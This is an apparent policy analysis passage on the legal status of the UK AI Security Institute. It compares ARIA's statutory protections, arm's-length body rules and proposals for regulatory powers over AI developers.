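ARIA, the research funding agency, has the kind of independence that Kyle seemed to promise. It became a legal entity on 25 January 2023 under the old business department. About two weeks later, Rishi Sunak created DSIT, which became ARIA's parent department, as reported in Research Professional News' *Framework agreement sets out funder’s relationship to parent department*. After the break-up of DSIT, ARIA presumably moved to the business department with the rest of science and innovation. If so, it has had three sponsors in under four years while its legal purpose has stayed the same.

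ARIA's protections are strongest over the choice of senior staff. Under the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022*, a minister appointed the first chief executive, but the chair appoints later ones after consulting the other non-executive members. These later appointments need the minister's consent, which the minister may withhold only if doing so is "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security".

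That exception is narrow for a body that funds speculative science, but it would be far wider for the institute, whose senior staff see secret information about weapons and whose work is mainly about national security. A minister who disliked a candidate's past criticism of an AI company could probably find a security reason to object. An Act for the institute would therefore need to set a tighter test, such as failed security vetting, and require the minister to give the reason in confidence to a parliamentary committee.

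Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA without a new Act of Parliament until February 2032, ten years after Parliament passed the Act that created it. After that, they can do so by regulations. Ten years' protection from impatient ministers would be useful to the institute, whose alignment research may take that long to produce results. Parliament could still repeal that protection whenever a government had the votes.

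Much of ARIA's relationship with government is outside the Act. DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), which the Treasury approved, sets out how ARIA and the department should work together but creates no legal powers or responsibilities. It also makes ARIA subject to other instructions from DSIT, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, where appropriate. DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) records that, two months after publishing the agreement, the department added a sentence asking ARIA to have regard to Britain's climate targets. The addition was mild and stated that it did not affect ARIA's freedoms. But a department could just as easily add a sentence about economic growth to an agreement with the institute.

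ARIA has been well funded, though the Act doesn't guarantee it any money. DSIT planned to more than double ARIA's budget by 2029–30 without raising the institute's, but that difference reflects what ministers wanted to fund and is weak evidence that legal form affects funding.

ARIA is a poor model for openness. Parliament left it outside the Freedom of Information Act, so copying its rules would take away the public's current right to request the institute's records.

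ARIA also has close links with AI companies. Its advisers include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Wikipedia's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, and its chair, Matt Clifford, took a lobbying role with Anthropic. Chi Onwurah asked in her House of Commons letter what stopped commercially valuable information from passing between Clifford's two posts, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by recusal. An institute chair with a similar second job might see unreleased models from that employer's rivals. An Act could forbid board members from working for a developer, and for the institute this rule may matter more than having a board.

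### The cost of a new body and the presumption against one

*The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s Length Bodies*, the government's official guidance, says departments should create such bodies only "as a last resort". They need approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the chief secretary to the Treasury before they announce any decision. It isn't publicly known whether Kyle had this approval when he talked about an arm's-length institute in November 2024. The Cabinet Office now hosts the institute, so its ministers would have to approve moving the institute out of their own department.

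The government became more hostile to arm's-length bodies in April 2025, when Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister, began a review of more than 300 of them. Departments had to justify each body, and the government intended to close, merge or take back any they could not. It had already announced that it would abolish NHS England, a very large NDPB, to return the health service to ministers' direct control. Kyle's plan, by contrast, was to give ministers less direct control of the institute.

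The review makes independence harder to argue for within government, but it doesn't show that independence would be wrong for the institute. The handbook's reasons for placing a function outside a department are that it needs external technical expertise and political impartiality, and testing AI models needs both. Burnham also made an exception for the OneGov Delivery Agency in 2026. Even a government determined to abolish NHS England needed new legislation to do it, so an Act gives a body some protection.

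Delay is a more serious problem. The policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* set out the Johnson government's plans for the agency in March 2021. Parliament passed the Act 11 months later, and the agency was legally established almost a year after that. On that timetable, a bill introduced in January 2027 would produce a new institute in November 2028, nine months before the latest date for the next general election. The institute already has staff and equipment, so it could probably go faster. But its managers would spend time on contracts, pensions and computer systems while new models arrived every few weeks.

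A separate body also needs its own board, lawyers, accountants and personnel staff. These would take a larger share of the institute's budget than of a big agency's, though the £120 million promised in October 2026 would make them easier to afford.

Easier hiring would partly make up for what the institute would lose by becoming an ordinary non-departmental public body. Its staff would not be civil servants, so it could set its own recruitment rules without special permission from the Civil Service Commission. It would have less freedom over salaries than over recruitment, because the Treasury also controls high pay in arm's-length bodies.

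Germany has been facing the same choice. It formally decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI safety and security institute, and *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) argues for a GmbH, the German form of private limited company, on grounds of pay and flexibility. Britain already owns a similar scientific body, the National Physical Laboratory. A company can hire more freely than a department, but the minister who owns it can usually replace its directors, so this form helps more with recruitment than with independence.

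### Closeness to ministers and the intelligence services

The institute's testers use secret knowledge about weapons. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that the testers were also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. Ministers might reasonably fear that the security services would share less with an outside body.

The arrangements for other public bodies suggest that a more independent institute could still share secrets. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, has been a non-departmental public body since 2021. GCHQ, the parent body of the National Cyber Security Centre, has had a basis in law since 1994 while remaining under a minister's authority. Sharing secrets depends on staff having security clearance and the trust of the intelligence agencies, and they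 can have both without being employed by a department.

Some civil service protections would disappear, however. The Civil Service Code would not apply to the staff of an ordinary NDPB, so the new body would need its own rule against ignoring inconvenient facts. Three older NDPBs employ civil servants, but the Cabinet Office regards these as exceptions and does not want any more, which rules out an arrangement that might have suited the institute well.

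Distance from the prime minister is harder to offset. Burnham read the directors' November letter to MPs himself, and an Act can't guarantee that sort of attention. An independent institute could have published the letter without asking him, but it might then have received no more attention than other expert warnings in the newspapers. Much would depend on personal relations, since Jade Leung could advise a prime minister who wanted her advice as well from an arm's-length body as from a directorate.

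Parliament could also require an independent institute to keep ministers informed. ARIA has to give its minister information on request, with exceptions for personal data and legally privileged material. A similar duty would let a minister see a dangerous result at once while leaving the institute's board to decide whether to publish it.

### An independent institute without powers

The Tony Blair Institute's paper has the most detailed published plan for the status of the AI Security Institute (AISI). The plan would make AISI an arm's-length technical body with "operational freedom and limited political control". AISI would develop ways to test models, promote international standards and help outside firms assess developers. It could still test models itself to advance the science, but developers would be responsible for showing that their products were safe.

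The Tony Blair Institute proposed that the AI Security Institute monitor whether companies keep binding safety commitments and report publicly on the results, while existing regulators enforce them. It did not want the AI Security Institute to be a regulator itself, because companies share information with scientists that they might hide from an enforcer. Under the proposal, ministers might have temporary powers to impose penalties, with safeguards against political misuse.

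One model for this was the National Data Guardian, an adviser on the use of patients' data who is independent of the health department by law. The guardian gives guidance and the Information Commissioner's Office holds the powers. The Tony Blair Institute also cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government unit for AI policy, as a warning from DSIT's own history. The centre was supposed to become independent but never did, and the institute judged that this had made it less effective.

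The plan would protect the institute's findings better than its access to models, which companies could still refuse. The institute might also lose the bargaining power of a department that negotiates with the same companies on other matters. After the White House's request in September 2026, access took 17 days to return, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. An independent institute would still have needed ministers to take up such a dispute with Washington.

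Companies would also probably not see a body that reported their violations to a regulator as a neutral scientific partner. Contributors to the paper included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and staff from Microsoft and Meta, though they did not necessarily endorse every point. The argument about trust may still be right, but companies are not impartial judges of it because they have an obvious reason to prefer a tester without powers.

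The paper also called for the institute to be more open about its budget, which would not require an Act. It put the government's allocation at £400 million up to the end of the decade, compared with £10 million to improve existing regulators' AI skills. DSIT later planned a total of £306 million for the five years from April 2025. Without a published account of earlier spending, an outsider cannot tell whether the rest of the £400 million was cut or had already been spent.

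Labour planned only a modest change to the institute's legal status. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government told the Commons science committee that statutory footing would strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. It intended to introduce separate binding rules for developers, so statutory footing alone would not have given the institute any more right to see a model than it has today.

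### Who should hold powers over developers

Others want the institute itself to have powers. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, argued in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025) that the government should put the institute on a statutory footing and give it "the regulatory powers necessary" to deal with the most advanced systems. This would give legal authority to a body that already has the expertise, whereas a new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists or borrow the institute's staff.

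Becoming a regulator would also change the institute's work. A regulator has to follow fair procedures, hear companies' objections and defend its decisions in court, so researchers would spend part of their time preparing evidence for lawyers. Companies would have reason to share only what the law required. OpenAI met the institute weekly before releasing GPT-5, and might not have done so with a regulator.

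The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, preferred a separate regulator. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, called for an AI bill, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, which the institute has largely stopped studying or never covered, so strengthening the institute would not have addressed those concerns.

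Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that a legal analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute had found that data protection and equality law often fail to protect people harmed by AI or give them an effective remedy. Some central government departments use AI in work that no specialist regulator oversees. Any body that examined those uses would need to be independent of the Cabinet Office, which promotes them.

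Legal powers are of little use without people to apply them. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and several told the human rights committee that they needed more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). In his October speech, Narayan similarly said the government would not "look to law alone" and stressed expert institutions. He is right that law alone is not enough, but Britain already has an expert institution in the AI Security Institute, which went weeks without access to a model because it had no right to see it.

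The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on what companies should have to do. The gaps it listed in November 2026 included the lack of independent checks on safety claims, evidence of safety before release, compulsory incident reporting, and powers to obtain models and halt their deployment. It also concluded that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable. On that view, a scientific body should report how dangerous a model is, and an elected minister should decide whether the country accepts the danger.

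That division of work makes sense for the decision to stop a model, which has large economic and diplomatic consequences, but less sense for the decision to examine one. If a minister decides case by case which companies must submit to testing, the conflict of interest that existed in DSIT returns, now with legal force. Parliament could avoid this by requiring every developer above a certain threshold to give the institute access, so nobody in government would have to single out a company.

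The clause that ministers proposed for the cyber-security bill in October would allow tests at their discretion, and the institute has most of the government's expertise for those tests. If Parliament passes the clause and the institute remains a directorate, ministers will be able to choose both which companies it inspects and when it publishes its findings.
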